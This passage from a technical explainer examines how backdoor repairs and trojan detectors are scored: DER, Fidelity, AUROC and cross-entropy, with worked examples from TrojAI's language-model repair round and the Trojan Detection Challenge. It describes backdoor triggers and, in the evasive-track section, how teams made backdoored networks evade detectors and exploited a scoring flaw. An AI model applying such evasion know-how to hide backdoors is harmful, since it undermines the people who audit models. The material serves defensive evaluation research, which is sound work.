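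DER and Fidelity can disagree much more than this. The next table shows both scores calculated from four published results, the CLP result from Iwahana and colleagues and three from the FT-SAM paper. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image.

| Defense, attack and dataset | ASR before and after | Accuracy before and after | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, patch, Tiny ImageNet | 100.0%, 0.3% | 62.0%, 35.1% | 0.864 | 0.565 |
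| Fine-tuning, Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 100.0%, 35.5% | 93.5%, 92.6% | 0.818 | 0.639 |
| ABL, SIG, CIFAR-10 | 97.9%, 0.0% | 84.5%, 48.1% | 0.807 | 0.569 |
| FT-SAM, all-to-all patch, Tiny ImageNet | 27.8%, 2.1% | 56.0%, 52.2% | 0.610 | 0.863 |

The first and last rows swap ranks. CLP lowered its model's accuracy by 27 points, or 43% of the original, and Fidelity is based on the relative drop. FT-SAM's low DER in the last row instead comes from a backdoor that was weak to begin with.

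### Weak backdoors

A repair cannot reduce the ASR by more than its starting value, a₀, so the highest possible DER is (1 + a₀) / 2, which is 0.6 for a backdoor that starts at 20%. In the all-to-all case above, the ceiling was 0.639 and FT-SAM reached 0.610. Against an ordinary patch attack on the same dataset, where the ASR started at 99.9%, it scored 0.977. FT-SAM's average over eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet is 0.922, but without the all-to-all attack it would be 0.966. An average DER therefore depends partly on how strong the evaluator's attacks were.

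Fidelity has no such ceiling because it divides by the starting ASR, but this makes it unstable when that ASR is small. Suppose the trigger works on 2 of 100 test prompts before a repair. If it works on 1 afterwards, the first factor is 0.5, and if it works on 3, the factor is −0.5. Now suppose a repair has no effect, and an evaluator measures the ASR before and after it on separate sets of 100 prompts. The standard error of the first factor is about 0.05 when the true ASR is 90%. When the true ASR is 5%, the standard error is about 0.6, so chance alone could make the repair look very effective or very harmful. Fidelity is undefined when the starting ASR is zero.

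Both scores are also misleading if a clean model already has a high ASR on the same triggered images. A repair that exactly undid the automobile-to-truck attack, lowering the ASR from 95% to the clean model's 91% without reducing accuracy, would have a DER of 0.52 and a Fidelity of 0.04. An evaluator could avoid this by measuring how much of the ASR in excess of the clean model's the repair removed, but neither formula includes the clean model's ASR.

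### What the clipping hides

The FT-SAM paper justifies the two "max" terms on the grounds that repairs rarely increase accuracy or ASR. In its own CIFAR-10 comparison, however, accuracy rose in 24 of 90 results. Twelve of these involve two clean-label attacks whose backdoored models were only about 84.5% accurate, against 92% to 94% for the other attacks, so the repairs could recover accuracy lost to the attack.

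Clipping changed the ranking for one of those attacks, in which the backdoored model started with an accuracy of 84.6% and an ASR of 99.9%. ANP left an accuracy of 82.6% and an ASR of 0.2%, for a DER of 0.989. FT-SAM left an accuracy of 90.7% and an ASR of 3.5%, for a DER of 0.982. FT-SAM's model was 8 points more accurate than ANP's and its ASR was 3 points higher, so it should rank first, since the DER weights the two measures equally. It ranks second because clipping sets its 6-point accuracy gain over the backdoored model to zero. Fidelity, which has no clipping, puts the two in the right order, with 1.035 for FT-SAM and 0.975 for ANP, although a value above 1 looks odd.

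Because of the other "max", the DER doesn't reflect increases in ASR. If a failed repair raises a backdoor's ASR from 20% to 100% without affecting accuracy, the DER is 0.5, the same as for doing nothing. Fidelity at least reflects the increase, falling to −4.

Negative Fidelity values can rank repairs in the wrong order, though. Suppose a repair raises the ASR from 50% to 60% and leaves accuracy at 93%, giving a Fidelity of −0.2. If the repair also cut accuracy to 10%, the second factor would shrink and Fidelity would rise to −0.02, so the worse repair would score higher. An evaluator who averages Fidelity over many models should therefore check for negative values first.

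Neither formula penalizes triggered images that are assigned to a wrong class other than the target. In the earlier example of 900 triggered images, a repair lowered the ASR from 90% to 5% but left a robust accuracy of only 45%. With no loss of clean accuracy, its DER is 0.925. The robust improvement rate, a variant of the DER, replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy. If robust accuracy was 10% before the repair, the variant gives (0.35 + 1) / 2, or 0.675. Like the DER and Fidelity, it still uses overall clean accuracy, so it would barely fall if a repair ruined accuracy on a single class.

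### TrojAI's language-model leaderboard

The most prominent use of Fidelity was in TrojAI's repair round for language models. According to NIST's web page for the round, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the hidden test set had 21 models, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B trained on 20,000 instruction prompts. NIST aimed for starting ASRs of 50%, 80% or 95%, give or take 10%, and inserted the trigger at a random place in each prompt. It provided 100 test prompts per model. A competitor's software could run for up to an hour on each model, without access to the test prompts.

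Seven entries appear on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, in order of Fidelity.

| Place | ASR after | MMLU, backdoored models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.520 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 0.507 |
| 3 | 76.1% | 59.1% | 59.0% | 0.455 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 0.447 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 55.5% | 55.3% | 0.418 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.298 |
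| 7 | 58.3% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0.224 |

Ranking by ASR alone would have put the bottom two entries first and second, although their models did no better on MMLU than random guessing. The second and seventh entries left their models with almost the same ASR, but their MMLU scores are 30 points apart. These results appear to be a good argument for a composite score, which kept two entries that ruined their models from winning.

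However, the Fidelity column does not follow from the other columns. Some discrepancy is normal, since an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose one backdoor starts at an ASR of 50% and another at 95%, and a repair removes the weaker one completely but leaves the stronger one unchanged, with no loss of accuracy. The two Fidelities are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Computed from the average ASRs, which are 72.5% before and 47.5% after, Fidelity would be 0.34.

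Averaging cannot explain the third entry's Fidelity, which the leaderboard gives as 0.455. The entry's ASR after repair was 76%, and since no ASR can start above 100%, the repairs removed at most 24% of the ASR on average. Fidelity could not have exceeded about 0.24 unless the repairs also made the models much better at MMLU.

The most likely explanation is that the average also includes the clean models, scored only on the share of MMLU they kept. The values in another column, MMLU averaged over all models, suggest that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and 9 did not. If every model started with an MMLU of 59% and every backdoor with an ASR of 80%, this rule reproduces all seven Fidelity values to within 0.014. The rule is still an inference from the numbers, because Reese and colleagues do not state it and NIST describes Fidelity as a metric for poisoned models.

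If the inference is correct, software that returned every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43, and beaten the bottom three entries. The leading score of 0.520 would be only about 0.09 above that baseline.

The same assumptions give a rough Fidelity for the 12 backdoored models alone. The second entry would lead with about 0.24. The sixth, whose models were reduced to guessing on MMLU, would come second with about 0.21, ahead of the leaderboard's winner with about 0.17. The sixth entry ranked near the bottom mainly because it damaged the nine clean models. On the backdoored ones, the formula still counts the MMLU points earned by guessing.

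Including clean models in the average is defensible, since users will repair many models that have no backdoor. But the result then depends on how many clean models the evaluator included. Separate averages for backdoored and clean models would have shown both how much of the backdoor each repair removed and how much it reduced accuracy on clean models.

### One score, two numbers or a curve

A composite score can rank defenses on a leaderboard and give developers a single number to maximize when they compare hundreds of settings. It is much safer to use than ASR alone. Often, though, the best defense is clear without deciding how to weigh accuracy against ASR. In the FT-SAM paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM averaged an ASR of 2.5% and an accuracy of 92.1%, better on both than seven of the eight other defenses. The eighth, Fine-Pruning, was only 0.04 points more accurate and left an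 ASR of 21.7%, so FT-SAM ranks first under almost any weighting.

On Tiny ImageNet, three of the eight defenses kept more accuracy than FT-SAM, so comparing them with it requires some judgment. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example, kept 55.8% accuracy against FT-SAM's 52.2%, but it left an average ASR of 41.8% against 1.2%. With these figures, a reader can weigh about 4 points of accuracy against about 41 points of ASR. The DERs alone, 0.736 for fine-tuning and 0.922 for FT-SAM, don't show how much of the gap comes from accuracy and how much from ASR.

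Even a pair of numbers describes a method at only one setting. In *TROJANZOO*, a platform for testing attacks and defenses, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that a single ASR and loss of accuracy are not enough to describe how well an attack can trade one for the other. To measure the trade-off, they varied the share of triggered inputs in the training data, kept the loss of accuracy within 3%, rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and plotted them against each other. For all seven attacks they plotted, a small loss of accuracy came with a large rise in ASR.

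Pang and colleagues then reduce each curve to the area under it, which brings back the problems of a single number. They write that an attack named IMC has the smallest area, but in their plot it has the largest, 0.966. With ASR on the vertical axis, a large area means a high ASR with little loss of accuracy, so the text probably has the direction reversed. The rescaling also hides how well an attack works. A fixed patch and an attack that varies the trigger's position both have an area of 0.852, yet with the same trigger size and transparency, they report ASRs of 72.4% for the patch and 11.5% for the other attack.

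Pang and colleagues separately report how much each defense lowers ASR and how much it lowers accuracy. The most robust input-cleaning method and the most robust model-retraining method each lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 to 12 points. Fine-Pruning lowered it by at most 0.4 points and worked against most attacks, but not against two whose triggers or models the attacker had optimized more thoroughly. Given these results, users who expect crude attacks could reasonably choose a different defense from users who expect sophisticated ones.

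The argument for a curve applies to repairs too, because most have a setting that controls how aggressive they are, such as a pruning threshold or a step size. Suppose two repairs start from an ASR of 100%, and an evaluator runs each at a gentle and an aggressive setting.

| Loss of accuracy | ASR after repair A | ASR after repair B | DER of A | DER of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 30% | 0.945 | 0.845 |
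| 3 points | 5% | 0% | 0.960 | 0.985 |

Repair A is better for a user who can accept losing 1 point of accuracy, and repair B is better for one who can accept losing 3. If the evaluator reported only the best DER of each repair, B would score higher and the first user might choose it over A.

Reporting the ASR at a few fixed losses of accuracy, such as 1, 2 and 5 points, would give most of the information in a full curve with fewer runs. Defenders could also use these results. They do not have the trigger, so they cannot tell which setting gives the lowest ASR, but they can measure accuracy on their own clean data, make the repair more aggressive until they reach the loss they will accept, and look up the ASR that evaluators measured at that loss. Song and colleagues instead set a limit on the ASR, which only someone with the trigger can do.

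Papers that report a composite score should also report the four values behind it, ASR and accuracy before and after the repair. Readers can then weigh removal against accuracy themselves and catch mistakes. For example, the FT-SAM paper gives ANP's result against SIG in two tables. Both list an accuracy of 83.87% and an ASR of 97.24% after the repair, but the DER is 0.500 in the first table and 0.456 in the second. Each DER is correct for the backdoored model that its own table lists under SIG, but that model has an accuracy of 84.49% and an ASR of 97.87% in the first table, and 92.65% and 95.89% in the second. The second table lists the first table's SIG model under a different attack, so one of the tables probably has its columns mixed up.

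## Scoring detectors over a population of models

Evaluators judge a detector by how well its scores separate the backdoored models in a test set from the clean ones, because a single score, such as 0.6 for one model, cannot be marked right or wrong by itself.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a detector scores eight sign classifiers, four backdoored and four clean. The table lists them from highest to lowest score, and each row gives the TPR and FPR from flagging that model and every model above it.

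| Score | Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Backdoored | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Backdoored | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Clean | 50% | 25% |
| 0.60 | Backdoored | 75% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Clean | 75% | 50% |
| 0.35 | Backdoored | 100% | 50% |
| 0.20 | Clean | 100% | 75% |
| 0.10 | Clean | 100% | 100% |

A plot of these TPRs against the FPRs is the detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It starts at zero on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the user flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by 0.25 at each backdoored model and right by 0.25 at each clean one. The area under the curve, the AUROC, consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so it equals 0.8125.

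Counting pairs gives the same number. Of the 16 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, the backdoored model scores higher in 13, and 13/16 is 0.8125. In the other three pairs, the clean model at 0.70 outscores two backdoored models and the clean model at 0.40 outscores one. The two calculations always agree because each column belongs to one clean model, and its height is the share of backdoored models that score higher than that model.

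The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every backdoored model scores above every clean one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were rating scans on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal".

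The AUROC compares pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so adding more clean models of the same sort does not systematically change it, though it would lower the precision. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. It doesn't give the TPR at any given threshold, since ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area.

### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

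If the scores are meant as probabilities, an evaluator can also check how close each one is to the truth. Let p be the score of a model and y its true status, 1 for backdoored and 0 for clean. Over N models,

cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ [ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any model, so each model adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A score of 0.95 for a backdoored model adds 0.05. A score of 0.70 for a clean model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and adds 1.20. A score of 0.999 for a clean model adds 6.9, and a score of exactly 1 makes the cross-entropy infinite. Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that reports 0.5 for every model gets ln 2, or 0.693, which people in the field use as the score for random guessing.

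The Brier score is the average squared distance from the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

A single model can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors in the Brier score, so confident mistakes raise it less than they raise cross-entropy. A detector that assigns every model a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

The next table compares five sets of scores for the same eight models. The extreme scores in the second row keep the original order but are close to 0 or 1 (0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.990, 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001). In the third row, extreme scores above 0.9 are set to 0.9 and those below 0.1 are set to 0.1.

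| Scores | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Same order, extreme values | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Extreme values clipped to 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.51 if backdoored, 0.49 if clean | 1.00 | 0.673 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for every model | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the scores in the first three rows classify the same six of the eight models correctly. The extreme scores have a much worse cross-entropy than a coin flip, because two of them are far on the wrong side of the threshold. Clipping nearly halves that cross-entropy, but it creates ties between models that the detector had ranked correctly, so the AUROC falls. The detector in the fourth row separates backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but its cross-entropy is only 0.02 lower than a coin flip's.

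A low cross-entropy guarantees a high AUROC. If a clean model scores at least as high as a backdoored one, their combined penalty is at least 2 · ln 2, with the minimum reached when both scores are 0.5. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the cross-entropy therefore cannot be lower than (1 − AUROC) · ln 2, so a detector with a cross-entropy of 0.07 must have an AUROC of at least about 0.90. The converse is not true. A detector that gave every backdoored model 0.002 and every clean one 0.001 would have an AUROC of 1 and a cross-entropy of about 3.1.

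### Why TrojAI changed its metric

TrojAI first judged detectors by cross-entropy. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) gives the goal as ln 2 / 2, or about 0.347, which is half the score from guessing 50% for every model. A detector that assigned 71% probability to the correct answer for every model would just reach it. The leaderboard also showed the Brier score and AUROC, but NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, states that the main table listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. If another submission from the same team had a higher AUROC, readers had to find it in the full list.

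Reese and colleagues describe the early detectors as reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the models it scores at 0.8 are backdoored. Suppose a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts and is right about 89 of 100 models. Scoring each yes as 0.89 and each no as 0.11 gives a cross-entropy of 0.347, which matches the goal. Using 0.99 and 0.01 raises it to 0.52, and using 0.999 and 0.001 raises it to 0.76, which is worse than scoring every model at 0.5. Teams could gain more by adjusting these numbers than by correcting several verdicts, and they spent a lot of time doing so. Many learned to clip their scores to avoid the largest penalties.

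A standard way to calibrate a detector is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

with a and b fitted to some models whose status is known. As long as a is positive, the order of the models does not change. Huster and Ekwedike used it on 40 small image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Their raw score measured how often an image change that fooled a classifier on one picture also pushed other pictures into a single class. As the listed size of the calibration set rose from 1 to 10, the cross-entropy fell from 0.382 to 0.275 while the AUROC stayed at 0.962. (The sets were balanced, so the sizes presumably count models of each kind.) By TrojAI's standard the detector would have failed at size 1 and passed at size 2, where its cross-entropy was 0.341, although it had learned nothing new about which models were backdoored.

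The two metrics also diverged in TrojAI's own rounds. The final report gives results for a detector that feeds simple statistics of a model's weights, such as their mean and spread, to a trained classifier. These are the results for four of its seven rounds.

| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 15, language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
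| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In round 18, a competitor who reported 0.5 for every model would have had a much better cross-entropy than this detector. The detector was still informative, since it ranked a backdoored model above a clean one 72% of the time (an AUROC of 0.72). Reese and colleagues attribute such results to occasional, highly confident mistakes. Calibration could have removed most of that penalty. If the scores of backdoored and clean models both followed bell curves of equal width, ideal calibration would lower the cross-entropy at this AUROC to about 0.61. Calibration could not have lowered it to 0.347, which requires an AUROC of about 0.93 under the same assumption.

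The TrojAI program eventually made AUROC its primary metric so that teams would compete on telling backdoored models from clean ones rather than on calibration. This was sensible for a research program meant to find out whether a method picks up any sign of a backdoor, since a method that does can be calibrated later.

### What a probability is good for

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but a company with one suspect classifier has nothing to rank it against. It needs to know how likely that classifier is to be backdoored. If deploying a backdoored classifier would be 20 times as harmful as rejecting a clean one, the company should reject any classifier whose probability of being backdoored is above 1/21, or about 5%. It can apply that rule directly to a calibrated probability, but with an uncalibrated score it would first have to use models known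 to be clean or backdoored to find which score corresponds to 5%.

Cross-entropy can also show that a detector is overconfident. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested seven versions of a detector that uses a weighted sum of a model's weights to separate clean models from backdoored ones. In round 13, where the test models differed from the training models and had different triggers, all seven had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.56. They had learned almost nothing that applied to the test models, so they should have reported probabilities near 0.5. The version that did best in most other rounds had an AUROC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14, which means it was often confidently wrong. Another version had a similar AUROC of 0.55, but its cross-entropy was 0.71, close to that of a coin flip.

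The choice of metric can also change which detector wins. In round 15, the main version of Huster and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.97 and a cross-entropy of 0.25, while the best competing entry had 0.99 and 0.34. The competitor ranked models slightly better, but its scores were less accurate as probabilities.

The round 13 results also show that calibration is limited by its dependence on the models used for it. Huster and colleagues had tuned their detector to minimize cross-entropy on held-out training models, but this did not help once the population changed. A change in the share of backdoored models is enough to make the probabilities wrong. If half of the calibration models have a backdoor, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a backdoor, but if only 1% of the models being scored have one, the same evidence implies a chance of about 8%. A user who knows roughly how common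 backdoors are can correct for this, but only if the original score was calibrated.

Evaluators could rank detectors by AUROC and also report each entry's cross-entropy after Platt scaling, using the same training models to scale every entry. Teams would then have little reason to spend weeks on clipping, and users would still learn how far to trust the probabilities.

### AUROC in the Trojan Detection Challenge

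A NeurIPS 2022 competition used AUROC from the start to score both detectors and the attacks meant to evade them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's design and results.

In the detection track, teams received 1,000 labeled networks and had to score 1,000 others. The networks were trained on four image datasets, and half had backdoors, which the organizers had trained to be harder to detect than usual. According to the competition's rules page, *Tracks*, a metric that summarizes precision and recall would break ties. The winning team, Exness, had an AUROC of 99.98%, followed by QCRI with 99.96% and HRI with 99.5%. The organizers also ran three well-known detectors for comparison, and the best had an AUROC of 73.7%.

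With 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, there are 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so Exness put about 50 pairs in the wrong order and QCRI about 100. A single clean network ranked above 50 backdoored ones could account for the difference between first and second place.

Teams still had to consider the scale of their scores under AUROC, because most winning entries used different methods for different datasets and the organizers apparently computed one AUROC over all the networks. Suppose a method for one dataset gives backdoored networks 0.9 and clean ones 0.7, while a method for another gives them 0.5 and 0.2. Each method separates its own networks perfectly. But if the datasets are equally large, a quarter of the backdoored-clean pairs in the combined set contain a backdoored network at 0.5 and a clean one at 0.7. These pairs are ranked wrongly, so the AUROC is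 only 75%.

In the evasive track, teams instead tried to make backdoored networks look clean. Each team trained 200 of these networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average ASR of at least 97%. The organizers ran three detectors on them and on clean networks. A team's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and lower was better. The maximum makes sense because a defender can use whichever detector works, so an attack must evade all three to score well.

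| Networks | Maximum AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 94.1% |
| Organizers' evasive backdoors | 73.9% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| Di Tang | 49.3% |

The organizers had overlooked a flaw in this metric, which takes the highest of three detectors' AUROCs. An AUROC of 10% is as useful to a defender as one of 90%, because reversing the scores turns one into the other. Yet a team whose networks had AUROCs of 50%, 45% and 10% would score 50%, as though no detector could do better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues report that the metric gave teams a reason to push two of the detectors below 50%. These two used fixed rules, one based on the network's accuracy and the other on its response to random triggers. The third detector, MNTD, trained on the submitted networks and could learn which direction was correct. Replacing each AUROC A with the larger of A and 1 − A before taking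 the maximum would have fixed the problem. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning entries still beat the organizers' backdoors after accounting for this flaw.

The maximum score over three detectors is also weak evidence of how other detectors will perform. For the final round, the organizers used NJUST's method to make backdoors for a new set of 1,000 networks and asked teams to detect them. MNTD had an AUROC of 49.8% on this set, no better than guessing, but two teams had 100%.

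### How precise an AUROC is

An AUROC from a limited number of models has a margin of error. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error (SE). For an AUROC of A measured on n_B backdoored and n_C clean models, it is

SE = √( [ A(1 − A) + (n_B − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n_B · n_C) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random backdoored models both outrank one clean model, and Q₂ is the probability that one backdoored model outranks two clean ones. These depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that simple approximations are usually close and slightly cautious:

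Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 20 models of each kind, the standard error is 0.051, so the 95% interval is about 0.90 ± 0.10. With ten times as many models, 200 of each kind, the interval is only about three times narrower, at 0.90 ± 0.03.

The 20 models of each kind form 400 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one badly scored clean model can put up to 20 of them in the wrong order. Q₁ and Q₂ account for this overlap. Treating the pairs as 400 independent observations would give ± 0.03 instead of ± 0.10.

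Some of TrojAI's test sets were even smaller, and one language-model round had 12 test models. If six had backdoors, an AUROC of 0.90 would have an interval of ± 0.19, which extends past 1. The formula is unreliable in such cases because the true interval extends further toward 0.5 than toward 1. At an AUROC of exactly 1, it gives a standard error of zero, which is no more believable than a standard error of zero for an ASR of zero.

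Sampling error also matters for the evasive track. At an AUROC of 50%, with 200 networks of each kind, the confidence interval is about ± 6 percentage points. The three winning scores lie within 5 points of each other, so their order could be due to chance. Reporting the highest of the three scores also adds a small upward bias. If all three detectors performed at chance and their errors were independent, the highest AUROC would average about 52.4%, almost exactly NJUST's score.

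NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives results on a holdout set of 100 models for five submissions that had already met the goal on the separate test set. The organizers published intervals for cross-entropy but not for AUROC, so the AUROC intervals in the table are calculated with Hanley and McNeil's formula, using 50 clean and 50 backdoored models.

| Submission | Cross-entropy | AUROC |
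|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first | 0.225 ± 0.098 | 0.971 ± 0.034 |
| IceTorch, second | 0.233 ± 0.083 | 0.969 ± 0.035 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 ± 0.117 | 0.920 ± 0.056 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 ± 0.123 | 0.895 ± 0.064 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 ± 0.127 | 0.895 ± 0.065 |

Three of the five submissions met the goal of 0.347 again on the holdout set, which NIST took as a sign that the teams had not overfitted to the test set. Of these three, only the two from IceTorch have intervals entirely below the goal. The intervals for the third, from Perspecta, and for the two submissions that missed the goal all include 0.347. It is therefore unclear from the data whether these last three detectors would meet the goal on a larger set of similar models.

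Cross-entropy and AUROC rank the submissions in the same order and separate them about equally well. On either metric, the gap between IceTorch's first submission and Cassandra-XF is slightly larger than sampling error would explain, but the gap between IceTorch and Perspecta is not. The AUROCs of trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, 0.8950 and 0.8946 before rounding, differ by one pair out of 2,500. Both scores include a half pair. A tied pair counts as half, so each submission had at least one tie, which can happen when a team clips its scores.

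Distinguishing two good detectors takes more models than most TrojAI rounds had. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95 requires 228 backdoored and 228 clean models for each detector. If half of the models in each test set had backdoors, only three of TrojAI's 25 detection rounds had enough. These numbers assume that each detector is tested on a separate set of models. TrojAI tested all detectors on the same models, which makes comparisons more precise because a difficult model affects every detector.

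An evaluator needs the individual scores to use that advantage. Readers can apply Hanley and McNeil's formula to almost any published result because it requires only the AUROC and the number of models of each kind. Evaluators who have the scores can estimate the standard error directly from them. Stata's *roctab* command does this by default, using a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988.

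## False positives on clean models and the choice of threshold

Most users of a detector can tolerate only a low FPR, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many backdoored models they catch at a low FPR.

### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90

Suppose detector A scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean model, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as the clean models. Its ROC curve starts at a TPR of 80% and an FPR of zero, then rises in a straight line to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 100%. Detector B scores every backdoored model above 80% of the clean models, and the remaining clean models have the same score distribution as the backdoored ones. Its curve rises in a straight line from zero to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 20%, then stays flat. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90, because the area under A's curve is 0.8 + 0.2/2 and the area under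 B's is 0.2/2 + 0.8.

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

The curves for A and B cross at an FPR of about 17%. A company that scraps every flagged classifier needs a low FPR and should choose A. B is better for a first screening, where flagged classifiers only go on to a more careful test. At an FPR of 20%, B detects every backdoored model, while A misses 16% of them.

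The TPR at a fixed FPR is the highest TPR that a detector reaches at any threshold whose FPR does not exceed a stated limit, such as 1%. It describes the user's situation, but it is hard to measure. With 50 clean models, the FPR changes in steps of 2 percentage points, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms and the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring clean model. Allowing one false alarm under a 1% limit requires at least 100 clean models.

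The partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. With α at 10%, the area is 0.081 for A and 0.025 for B, so their average TPRs are 81% and 25%, while random scores would average 5%. Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, rescales the partial AUROC so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. On that scale A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.61, so a paper has to state which version it reports. The partial AUROC usually depends less on one clean model than the TPR at a fixed FPR does, but it averages over FPRs at which the user will never operate.

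### How often a flag is right

Let π be the base rate, the share of backdoored models in the population where someone uses the detector. The share of flags that are right, which is the precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Take a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and let it scan 100,000 models.

| Base rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
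|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Evaluators often build test sets in which half the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge, so they measure the precision in the first row. Nobody knows the base rate among models that people download, but it is presumably far below one half.

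Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this kind of calculation for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than the detection rate does, because nearly all network activity is harmless.

A flag multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by TPR / FPR, which is 18 for this detector. A flag can be strong evidence about a model that was already suspect. If a company has other reasons to put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a flag raises it to 67%. For a model picked at random from a population with one backdoor per 1,000, a flag raises the chance only to 1.8%. The FPR would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags in that population to be correct.

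The base rate can also change whether A or B is the better choice. Suppose accepting a backdoored model is 20 times as bad as rejecting a clean one, and each user picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The table gives the expected loss per model, where rejecting one clean model counts as a loss of 1.

| Policy | 1% backdoored | 50% backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every model | 0.20 | 10 |
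| Reject every model | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Use detector A | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Use detector B | 0.198 | 0.10 |

When 1% of the models are backdoored, A cuts the expected loss by four fifths and B is hardly worth running. When half are backdoored, a user of A can do no better than reject every model, while B reduces the expected loss to a fifth of what rejecting every model would give.

### How many clean models it takes

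As with an ASR of zero, an FPR of zero on a small test set may hide a substantial true rate. If the true FPR is u, the chance of no false alarm among n independent clean models is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
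| 300 | 1.0% |

A single false alarm among 20 gives a measured FPR of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 21.6%.

Confirming an FPR of 0.09% would require testing more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest test set in TrojAI's first 12 rounds had 252 clean models. Evaluators therefore seldom have enough clean models to tell whether a detector's FPR is low enough for a population in which backdoors are rare, although they can have enough when backdoors are common.

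### Where thresholds come from

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector from 2019, applies a fixed rule to each model on its own. For every class, it searches for the smallest change to an image that sends all images to that class. A backdoor gives its target class a shortcut, so the change for that class should be unusually small. If s is the size of the change for one class, m the median size over all classes, and MAD the median distance of the sizes from m, then

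anomaly index = |s − m| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The usual rule is to flag the model if any class with a size below the median has an index above 2.

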